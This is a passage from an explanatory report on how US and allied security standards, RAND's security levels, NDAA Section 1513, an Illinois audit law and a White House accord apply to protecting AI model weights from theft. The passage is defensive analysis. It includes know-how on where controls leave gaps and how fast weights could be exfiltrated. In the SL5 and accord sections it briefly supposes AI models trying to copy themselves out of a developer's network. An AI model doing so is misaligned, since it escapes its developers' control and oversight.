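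Some uses of the model would bring at least one copy of the weights into scope:

- If the developer runs the model on the maintenance records, the server that does so processes CUI. The copy of the weights on that server is then on an assessed machine, but the developer's other copies are not.
- If the developer trains the model further on the records, the new weights may reproduce parts of them. The developer should ask the Pentagon whether to treat those weights as CUI, and the original weights would still fall outside the rules.
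- If the Pentagon pays for the training and marks the resulting weights as CUI, the developer has to protect every copy, as the machine shop has to protect every copy of the drawing.

According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*, a US law on AI security lists model weights among the things contractors must protect.

A British certificate would be more informative about model weights because it covers business-critical systems, and an AI developer could hardly argue that the computers running its models aren't critical to its business. The certificate might still not cover older weights stored on an archive server.

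If the developer voluntarily includes every system that holds the weights in its CMMC assessment, the assessors apply all 110 requirements to those systems. The certificate is then as informative about the weights as a Level 2 certificate can be.

### A numbered document and a file of weights

The table compares a file of model weights on a company network with a Top Secret report in a safe, because cleared sites have guarded secrets on paper for decades.

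| | Top Secret report in a cleared site | Weights on a company network |
|---|---|---|
| Counting copies | Each copy has a number, and staff sign for every transfer | Each group of processors that runs the model holds a copy, and the total changes during the day |
| Noticing theft | A missing copy turns up in the yearly inventory | Nothing is missing, so only records of access and traffic can reveal a copy |
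| The boundary to guard | A safe, a room and a building | Every connection, account and storage device that leads to the file |
| What an inspector can see | The numbered copies themselves | Settings, records and demonstrations |

An AI developer makes many copies of a model's weights in ordinary work. During training, it regularly saves the whole model so that a crash won't erase weeks of computing. It also makes backups and smaller versions that are cheaper to run. When it offers the model to customers, it loads copies into the memory of many machines, and it may add more in the morning and remove them at night. A custodian could not number all these copies by hand. The developer can instead keep an automatic register and allow only listed machines to load the file, which works better when the copies are kept in few places. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND,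 2024) recommended keeping all copies on a limited number of systems with controlled access and monitoring.

Theft of paper documents is also hard to notice, because a spy who photographs a report leaves the original in the safe. But the spy has to enter the room, and even a few photographed pages are useful. A thief who copies a tenth of a weights file has very little, because the model needs nearly all of its numbers to work. The developer therefore has a better chance than the cleared site of interrupting a theft before it does much harm, provided that someone is watching.

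An AI developer's boundary is harder to defend than a cleared site's. A cleared site never needs to send classified material to the public, but a company that sells access to a model has to send the model's answers to customers all day and can't cut that connection without closing the business. Researchers also need to work with the weights, possibly from several cities.

An inspector at a cleared site can check the documents in the safe against the register and know the same day whether one is missing. Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so finding it there does not show whether anyone has taken a copy. The inspector can read the firewall's settings, check who opened the file last month, and ask an employee without permission to try to open it. The most informative check would be to have the developer send a harmless file of the same size out of the network, to see whether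 anything stops it and how soon anyone notices. NIST SP 800-171 does not require such a test, although the British standard has a similar one from Level 2 up.

### How long a copy takes to leave

The size of the file determines how much time the developer has to react. Suppose the model has one trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights, and stores each in one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The time to send it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

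time in seconds = 8 × parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ bits per second

| Outbound speed | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years |

An office connection can easily reach 1 Gbit/s, fast enough for a transfer of the weights that starts at midnight to finish before staff arrive. Staff who review network records daily would then discover the transfer too late to stop it. At 10 Mbit/s the transfer would take about nine days, so they would have about nine chances to stop it. The developer should calculate the transfer time for the smallest version of the model that still works well, because a version that stores each parameter in half a byte takes half as long to send as one that uses a full byte.

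Slowing the connection does not protect the machine shop's bracket drawing. The file might be five megabytes, which takes four seconds to send at 10 Mbit/s and less than seven minutes at 100 kbit/s. This may be why NIST SP 800-171 sets no limit on how much data can leave a network. It is meant for information that usually comes in small files, and a limit strict enough to protect those files would stop ordinary work.

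### Five requirements applied to the weights

Several of the 110 requirements deal with data leaving a network, or with the log-ins and disks through which a thief could reach it.

Requirement 3.1.3 is to control the flow of controlled unclassified information (CUI) in accordance with approved authorizations. It concerns where information may travel rather than who may see it. Applied to model weights, it would require the developer to decide which machines may send the file to which others, and to enforce that decision. For example, the developer might allow transfers only from the training cluster to the machines that serve customers. This is the most relevant of the 110 requirements, but the developer writes the authorizations itself, so it could authorize copies on every researcher's workstation and still pass. Four of the five assessment objectives concern whether the developer has defined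 its rules, and only one concerns whether it enforces them.

Under requirement 3.13.6, the company blocks all network traffic by default and allows only what it has expressly permitted. The rule applies to outgoing as well as incoming traffic, according to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, an online copy of the requirements. It closes connections that nobody needs or would think to watch, but the permitted ones stay open. Truyo's *SC.L2-3.13.6* gives the example of a company that blocks everything and then permits outgoing web traffic because its applications need it. That company meets the requirement without limiting how much data may leave by the permitted route.

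Requirement 3.14.6 is to monitor systems, including incoming and outgoing traffic, to detect attacks. This gives the developer a chance of noticing a terabyte leaving its network. The standard does not set a traffic volume that should raise an alarm or a deadline for responding to one. If a technician reads the alarm the next morning, there is still time to stop the transfer at 10 Mbit/s but not at 1 Gbit/s, and an assessor could accept the same monitoring in both cases.

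Requirement 3.5.3, which calls for multi-factor authentication, makes stolen passwords less useful to a thief at both the developer and the machine shop. But programs do most of the reading of a weights file, and they can't use a phone as a second factor. They identify themselves with digital keys, which come under other requirements, so the developer has to protect those keys as carefully as its employees' log-ins.

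**Protection of stored data.** Requirement 3.13.16 is to protect the confidentiality of CUI at rest, meaning while it is stored on a disk or other medium. Companies usually do this by encrypting it. Encryption protects the weights from someone who steals a disk, finds a discarded one or obtains a backup, but not from a person or program that has permission to use the decryption key.

The scoring rules deduct 5 points each for failing to deny traffic by default or to monitor it, but 1 point each for failing to control information flow or to protect stored data. Because companies can generally fix one-point gaps later, a developer could win a contract with a conditional certificate before it had decided where its weights may be sent or encrypted the disks that hold them. This order of work may be sensible for a company with ordinary drawings, but it is a poor one for a company whose main asset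 is one very large file.

### What Level 2 leaves open

A developer that meets all 110 requirements still has important gaps in three areas: the weights while the model is running, employees with valid access, and the volume of outgoing data.

A processor can't ordinarily compute with encrypted numbers, so the weights must be readable inside the machine whenever the model runs. Encryption at rest and in transit does not protect them then, and NIST SP 800-171 does not require a company to protect data cryptographically while using it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for developers who expect attacks by the most capable states, proposes decrypting the weights only inside the processor and encrypting them again before they leave. The processor would also block access from the host computer. Current products do this only in part. For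 example, the memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell processors depends on a separate chip in the host computer, and the makers of commercial products don't promise to resist physical attacks.

To guard against insiders, the standard does require companies to screen people before giving them access to CUI, train them to recognize signs of an insider threat, limit their access to what their work requires, and separate duties so that one person can't easily do harm alone. These rules may be enough for a machinist, but a researcher who improves a model may need regular access to its weights and could copy them even if the company follows every rule. The usual remedy is to require a second authorized person for the most sensitive operations. NIST SP 800-171 doesn't require this, though the rules for destroying Top Secret documents do.

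Thiergart and colleagues recommend limiting the volume of outgoing data in hardware, so that an intruder who takes over the software still can't raise the limit. They assume that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the protected area. A public service that produced a million words a second, at about six bytes a word, would send out 48 Mbit/s. At that speed, a terabyte of weights could be copied in less than two days, so a limit that leaves room for the service's answers would hardly slow a thief. An internal research team that needs a thousand words a second uses only 48 kbit/s. The developer could set the limit at 100 kbit/s, and copying the weights would then take two and a half years. A hardware limit therefore suits a model that the developer keeps for its own research better than one that it sells to millions of people.

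NIST SP 800-172 fills some of these gaps. The 24 requirements that the Pentagon took from its 2021 edition for the now suspended CMMC Level 3 include round-the-clock security monitoring, active searches for undetected intruders, yearly break-in tests by experts, controlled transfers between separate parts of a network, and isolation of systems. Each would help protect weights. The Pentagon left out the edition's two-person rule for critical operations. None of the edition's 35 requirements limits the volume of outgoing data.

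NIST finished a new edition of SP 800-172 on May 13, 2026. It is meant for CUI connected with a "high value asset" or "critical program", according to the law firm Wiley's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), and the Pentagon had not yet adopted it for CMMC. Pillitteri and Ross (2026), in *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, don't expect agencies to select all the requirements. Each agency chooses them based on its own risk assessment, so a company that "meets SP 800-172" could have met quite different requirements depending on the customer.

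### RAND's five levels

A CMMC level indicates which requirements a company has met. Nevo and colleagues chose a different basis for AI developers. They began with the attackers and asked what a developer would need in order to stop each kind. Their report identified 38 distinct ways of attacking model weights and estimated how feasible each would be for different groups, as the security company Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* explains. Irregular's chief executive is a co-author. The result was five security levels, each of which should probably stop the attackers in its row and the rows above:

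| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
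| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

For each level, the report proposes a set of measures, which Nevo and colleagues call preliminary benchmarks and which are expert estimates. Nobody has published an experiment in which teams with these budgets attack developers at each level, so a developer that adopts every SL3 measure has good reason to hope, but no proof, that a criminal group would fail.

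The closest published comparison with government standards is another RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). It compares the 126 measures proposed for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of rules, including NIST SP 800-53, the large catalogue from which NIST drew most of SP 800-171. None of the five has an explicit standard for several of the measures, including monitoring of how people and programs interact with the weights, limiters on outgoing data, repeated attempts by the developer's own testers to get the weights out, vetting of investors, and four independent layers of security.

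Mitch and colleagues did not check the measures against CMMC, but a measure missing from SP 800-53 is very likely missing from a shorter standard based on it. For the other measures, comparing CMMC with RAND's levels requires judgment based on the two texts. If the developer included its weights in the certificate's scope, Level 2 would probably put it near SL2. Level 2's 110 requirements deal with unpatched software, weak log-ins, open connections and missing records, which are the weaknesses that opportunistic attackers look for. Level 2 falls short of SL3 because SL3 covers insiders and Level 2 contains no measures specific to weights. The suspended Level 3 would come closer but would still lack the two-person rule. Neither CMMC level seems close to SL4. If the weights are outside the scope, the certificate doesn't support assigning them any RAND level.

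This estimate could be off by a level in either direction for a particular company. Some developers do much more than their certificates require, and others may let their security slip after the assessment. Hiring experts to attack the system with roughly the time and money in RAND's table would give much better evidence than comparing lists.

### Standards written for AI developers

Work since 2025 has concentrated on the highest level and on the rules that government agencies might apply.

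Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025 with participants from AI companies, government and data centers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialized hardware. It is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53.

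The draft would put the weights back into something like a cleared site. They would stay in "weight enclaves", parts of a network with no outside connection, each confined to a single building. Staff could run only tested and digitally signed code, and would have to carry any large transfer between buildings on encrypted disks. The rooms would follow the construction rules for American intelligence facilities, with shielding against radio signals and no windows where safety codes allow it. Two authorized people would have to be present at all times, and anyone without the highest of five staff trust levels would need an escort.

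Many of these measures restore protections that paper documents had by default. A courier with an encrypted disk is slow and visible, and the developer can record who carried the disk and when. But the rules are a considerable burden. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be unable to train a single model across several distant sites under them. They also doubt whether a private company can vet employees well enough against a determined state without the government's help, which a machine shop with a facility clearance already has. Their draft treats AI models that might try to copy themselves out of the network as another kind of insider. Many of the same defenses would apply, though this version has no measures designed specifically for such models.

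The draft has no assessors and no certificate. The plan is to map it to the Pentagon's cloud security rules for secret data and to the highest FedRAMP baseline, both more demanding than CMMC Level 2. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to develop the missing pieces, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Such a program would be unnecessary if developers could already buy what SL5 requires.

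In August 2025, NIST proposed "overlays" for a more ordinary level of protection. These select and adapt SP 800-53 controls for AI systems. A January 2026 outline (NIST, 2026) covers organizations that use predictive AI and assumes they have already adopted the SP 800-53 baseline for moderate-impact systems. SP 800-171 comes from the same baseline, so a company with a CMMC certificate would find that starting point familiar. The overlays are voluntary, and a developer can't earn a certificate by adopting them.

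In one illustrative plan from Mitch and colleagues, a developer that wanted to sell to federal agencies would need an authorization based on an audit by an accredited outside firm. The developer would need the equivalent of SL1 to SL3 for personal or financial data, SL4 for law enforcement or critical infrastructure data, and SL5 for Secret and Top Secret data. An authorization might last two years, and the developer would need a new assessment after any major change to the model. The shorter period makes sense because an AI developer may replace its main model and much of its computing equipment during the three years that a CMMC certificate lasts. But the proposed tiers follow the sensitivity of the government's data, so a very capable model that only handled personnel files would be in the lowest tier, even though its weights would be just as valuable to a thief.

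Weights are also only part of what a rival could steal. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the methods and design knowledge behind a model. It lists 44 ways of attacking them and notes that someone could pass on some of these insights in a brief conversation. A limit on outgoing data would not prevent that. Clearances and need-to-know rules would help more, but a CMMC certificate barely covers either.

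### What the certificate is still worth

A defender of CMMC could answer that few thieves need to defeat a processor's memory protection. An intruder who can get in with a stolen password or through outdated software has no reason to try anything harder. In 2019, the Inspector General's auditors found that defense contractors were failing at these basics. AI developers may be better at them, but an outsider can't know that without a check. The SL5 draft relies on most of the controls in existing high-security standards and adds its own. A developer with shielded rooms but careless log-ins would be badly protected, and a Level 2 assessment would find the careless log-ins if it covered them.

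This is a good argument for requiring at least something like Level 2 for weights, but it is harder to say how much theft such a certificate would prevent. Mitch and colleagues studied compliance programs in several industries, including the Pentagon's contract clause and the classified system. They could not determine which produced the best security, because companies publish so little about their breaches. They also cite a study of the payment card industry's program, in which some scanning tools used for certification missed known weaknesses, and companies with serious unresolved faults received certificates.

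The other part of the defense is that the manager's yearly affirmation exposes the company to liability under the False Claims Act. The threat of liability may work better on an AI developer than on a machine shop, because a developer with 1,500 employees has many potential whistleblowers who understand network security.

The threat mostly concerns the Pentagon's data, however. If the developer lost its own weights from a cluster outside the scope, its statement about the records could still be true. Even in a successful case, the size of the contract would limit the damages, whatever the value of the model. On a $4 million contract, three times the government's loss would be at most $12 million, plus penalties. A developer that spent far more than that on training has a stronger reason of its own to protect the weights, although Mitch and colleagues warn that competition can push developers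 to put speed ahead of security.

A customer could close part of this gap with a contract that lists the weights as information the developer must protect and requires an assessment of every system that holds them. The manager's yearly statement would then cover the weights too. The customer would still have to add measures that the 110 requirements lack, beginning with a limit on outgoing data and a yearly test in which someone tries to send out a file as large as the model.

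## A US law that brings AI models into defense contract security

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, the yearly defense policy law enacted on December 18, 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security practices for the AI systems the Pentagon acquires, including their model weights. The Pentagon must then write the framework into its contracts so that contractors have to follow it. As of December 2026, the Pentagon did not appear to have published the framework, a draft or a proposed contract clause. If it had not, the section had not yet given AI developers any new duties.

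### Which models and companies the law covers

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), available in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, covers any AI or machine learning system that the Pentagon acquires and the components used to develop and deploy it. These include source code, model weights, training data, details of methods and algorithms, and software for testing whether the system can be trusted. The law therefore applies to the design knowledge behind a model, which a CMMC certificate hardly covers.

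CMMC usually doesn't cover a developer's model weights because they aren't government information, but Section 1513 covers them if the government uses the system. The developer with 1,500 employees built the Pentagon a tool for predicting which aircraft parts will fail, so the law covers the tool's weights. If the developer made the tool by training a general-purpose model further, the law probably covers the general model's weights too, since they were used to develop the tool. The law doesn't cover the developer's newest model, which a foreign intelligence service might want most, because the Pentagon hasn't bought it and it wasn't used to develop the tool.

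The duties would fall on any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon. The law doesn't define "acquired", but the mention of hosting suggests that it includes models that officials use online without receiving a copy. The law doesn't cover a cloud company that stores the developer's weights but has no agreement with the Pentagon. Section 1513 doesn't require contractors to pass the duties on to their subcontractors, so the Pentagon would have to put that requirement in the contract clause, as it did for drawings.

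A developer with no Pentagon agreement has no duties under the section, however capable its models are. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies but not with Anthropic, which has been in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. If a developer lost its last Pentagon contract over a dispute like this, the law would stop covering its model weights.

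### What the framework has to contain

The framework must address the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data, tampering by adversaries, counterfeit parts, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data so that the model misbehaves. It must also cover training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The item on insider threats refers to the Pentagon's own workforce. The law doesn't mention researchers at the developer who have valid access to the weights, although the Pentagon could deal with them under the item on theft.

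The rules must be stricter the more harm the theft of a system, or tampering with it, would do to national security or foreign policy. A very capable model that only reads maintenance records could therefore face strict rules, which it would not under the tiers that Mitch and colleagues illustrated.

For the most capable AI systems, the strictest requirements must give protection "similar to" that of national security systems, the government networks used for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. That is much more than CMMC Level 2 requires, or than the suspended Level 3 would have required. The law also resembles RAND's approach of starting from the attacker, since the Pentagon must give priority to the systems that would most interest cyber attackers.

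The law also requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefit of reducing security risks against the harm that slower AI development and deployment would do to the Pentagon, national security and US technological leadership. The Pentagon must tailor the requirements narrowly to what each company does, so a company that only hosts a model might be exempt from rules on training data. The law does not list developers' own expenses among the harms to consider, whereas the expense to small companies was the main reason for suspending CMMC's second phase.

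These instructions could conflict. The weight enclaves in the SL5 draft, for example, might come close to the protection of a national security system. An official worried about losing the lead in AI could reject them as too slow, while another could answer that a rival would gain more from stealing the finished model than from a few months' delay. The law gives no method for settling this, and the word "similar" leaves the Pentagon considerable room for interpretation.

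The section required an update to the congressional defense committees within 180 days, by June 16, 2026, but set no other deadline, including for the framework or the contract rule. The framework must include its own timetable, budget and measures of progress, so the Pentagon has no milestones to meet until it publishes the framework. The update did not have to be public, so the work may be further along than outsiders can see.

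Two other sections of the same act are easy to confuse with this one. Section 1512 concerns the Pentagon's own policies on AI security and required a report by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Section 6601 requires the director of the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by other countries, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025). That guidance could supply much of the technical content needed for Section 1513.

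### Building on a suspended program

As far as feasible, the Pentagon must draw on NIST's SP 800 series, which includes SP 800-171, and extend its existing security programs, including CMMC. It must then amend the DFARS or take similar action to make the requirements binding on contractors. When Congress passed the law, CMMC was five weeks into its first phase and the Pentagon still planned to require outside assessments from November 2026. The Pentagon suspended those assessments on July 13, four weeks after the update to Congress was due, so any plan in that update may already be out of date.

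The Pentagon could still extend the 110 requirements to AI developers, but buyers may not currently require an outside assessor to check them. If it extended CMMC as it stood in December 2026, an AI developer would assess how well it protects its own model weights and have a senior manager affirm the result. Section 1513 would allow this, because it doesn't specify who must check the contractor.

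That would be a poor choice for the largest developers, because the reasons for the suspension hardly apply to them. The price of an assessment, which may keep a machine shop out of defense work, won't deter a company that spends billions on computing. The shortage of assessors matters less too, because DIBCAC could itself assess the eight companies in the May announcement. It would need people who understand computing clusters as well as office networks, but hiring or training a few seems manageable.

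Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a different approach on September 29, 2026, when they introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. These companies would have to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of model weights, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would also have 72 hours to report anything that poses an acute national security risk.

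The bill would cover threats from the developer's own employees, which Section 1513 leaves vague. Recertification every 90 days would also catch changes sooner than CMMC's annual affirmation. But the Pentagon would still be relying on the companies' descriptions of their own security. The developer with the aircraft parts tool, which had a $4 million contract, would be well below the threshold. In October, the bill was with the Senate Armed Services Committee and was not law.

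### Audits in Illinois and under the White House accord

Two other measures from 2026 would send outside auditors to AI developers, whether or not they have defense contracts. Illinois passed a law requiring yearly audits, and six technology companies made a voluntary agreement with the White House to hire auditors.

| | Section 1513 | Illinois law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Not yet decided | An independent auditor hired by the developer each year | An outside auditor or evaluator hired by the company |
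| Against what | A Pentagon framework | The law's rules and the developer's own published framework | The company's own controls |
| Weights | Yes, for systems the Pentagon acquires | Yes, if "unreleased" | Not mentioned |
| December 2026 | No published framework found | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Companies due to hire auditors by December 31 |

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. From January 1, 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological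 weapon.

The developer must also hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Illinois requires auditors to be competent but, unlike CMMC, has no accreditation body to approve them beforehand.

The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The Illinois law doesn't define "unreleased", but the term most naturally covers weights that the developer has not published, including those of models offered through an online service. On that reading, the law covers the newest model, which Section 1513 does not.

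The law sets no minimum protection for the weights, though. The auditor should report a deviation if a developer promises to review outgoing traffic every hour but does so once a week. A developer that promises only a weekly review and carries it out passes, even though a thief could copy the weights in a night. The framework must also explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards, and committing to a demanding standard would give the auditor something firmer to check against.

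The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the audit report within 30 days, but it may redact whatever is necessary to protect its cyber security. Illinois officials also receive a redacted report. Details of how a company guards its weights could well be redacted, so a reader might learn that the developer followed its practices without learning what they were.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The law protects employees who report violations but, unlike the False Claims Act, doesn't let private citizens sue.

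The reporting rule also has a gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A spy's copying a model would not be enough to trigger a report. The Pentagon's clause 7012 does not make reporting depend on death or injury.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is a one-page voluntary agreement between President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities in areas such as cyber security and chemical threats, and to keep the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks these controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent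 board members receives the reports.

The commitments don't mention model weights or their theft. In the accord, "cybersecurity" refers to what a model might do to other people's computers. The controls could still help protect weights, but only if a model tried to copy itself out of the developer's network, since it would have to reach systems it isn't meant to reach. They wouldn't help against a thief who used a stolen password.

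The accord sets no single testing method and no common government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, at a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors will therefore start work before there are agreed standards to audit against.

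### Whether an audit made abroad would count

Suppose a British AI developer holds a Level 2 Defence Cyber Certification covering the computers that store its model weights. It sells a model to the Pentagon and to customers in Illinois, and is large enough for the Illinois audit rule to apply.

Section 1513 does not provide for foreign audits. Its duties apply to any company with a qualifying agreement, wherever it is based. If the Pentagon built the framework on CMMC, it would probably continue to reject foreign certificates. But the section does not require it to reject them, and the Pentagon has more to gain from accepting foreign evidence about AI security than it had with machine shops. The British standard includes a yearly data-theft test, so the Pentagon might learn more about the security of model weights from a British certificate than from its own.

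Illinois does not require the auditor to be American. The developer could hire a competent, independent British firm, and one visit could serve for both the British certification and the Illinois audit. The firm would still have to judge compliance with the Illinois rules and write the report that the law prescribes, so the British certificate alone would not be enough.

Illinois lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of state rules if it is at least as strict on incident reports and outside audits and deals with catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. Similar provisions in California and New York cover only incident reporting, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Section 1513 is unlikely to qualify because it is about securing the Pentagon's AI systems and requires no outside audit. The accord is voluntary and has no binding requirements. An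 ally's audit could count in Illinois only if a federal rule accepted it and the state then approved that rule.

Illinois keeps some control when it accepts a federal rule, because a developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it also violates Illinois law. The Pentagon could do the same with allied certificates, for example by accepting a British certificate in place of an American one and making any breach of the British standard a breach of the American contract. American officials would still depend on British assessors to find the breach, but they could act on it without Britain's permission.

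The question of whether a foreign audit can replace an American one does not arise under the accord, because all six signatories are American companies that choose their own auditors and could hire a British firm. The audit reports go to the companies' boards, so an ally that wanted to rely on one would have to ask the company for it.

The accord leaves open the possibility that its commitments will become law. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of the force's creation on October 4, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If Congress then required outside audits and incident reports, complying with its rules might also satisfy Illinois's requirements. In that case, an audit from a foreign developer's home country would count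 under both federal and Illinois rules if Congress chose to accept it.
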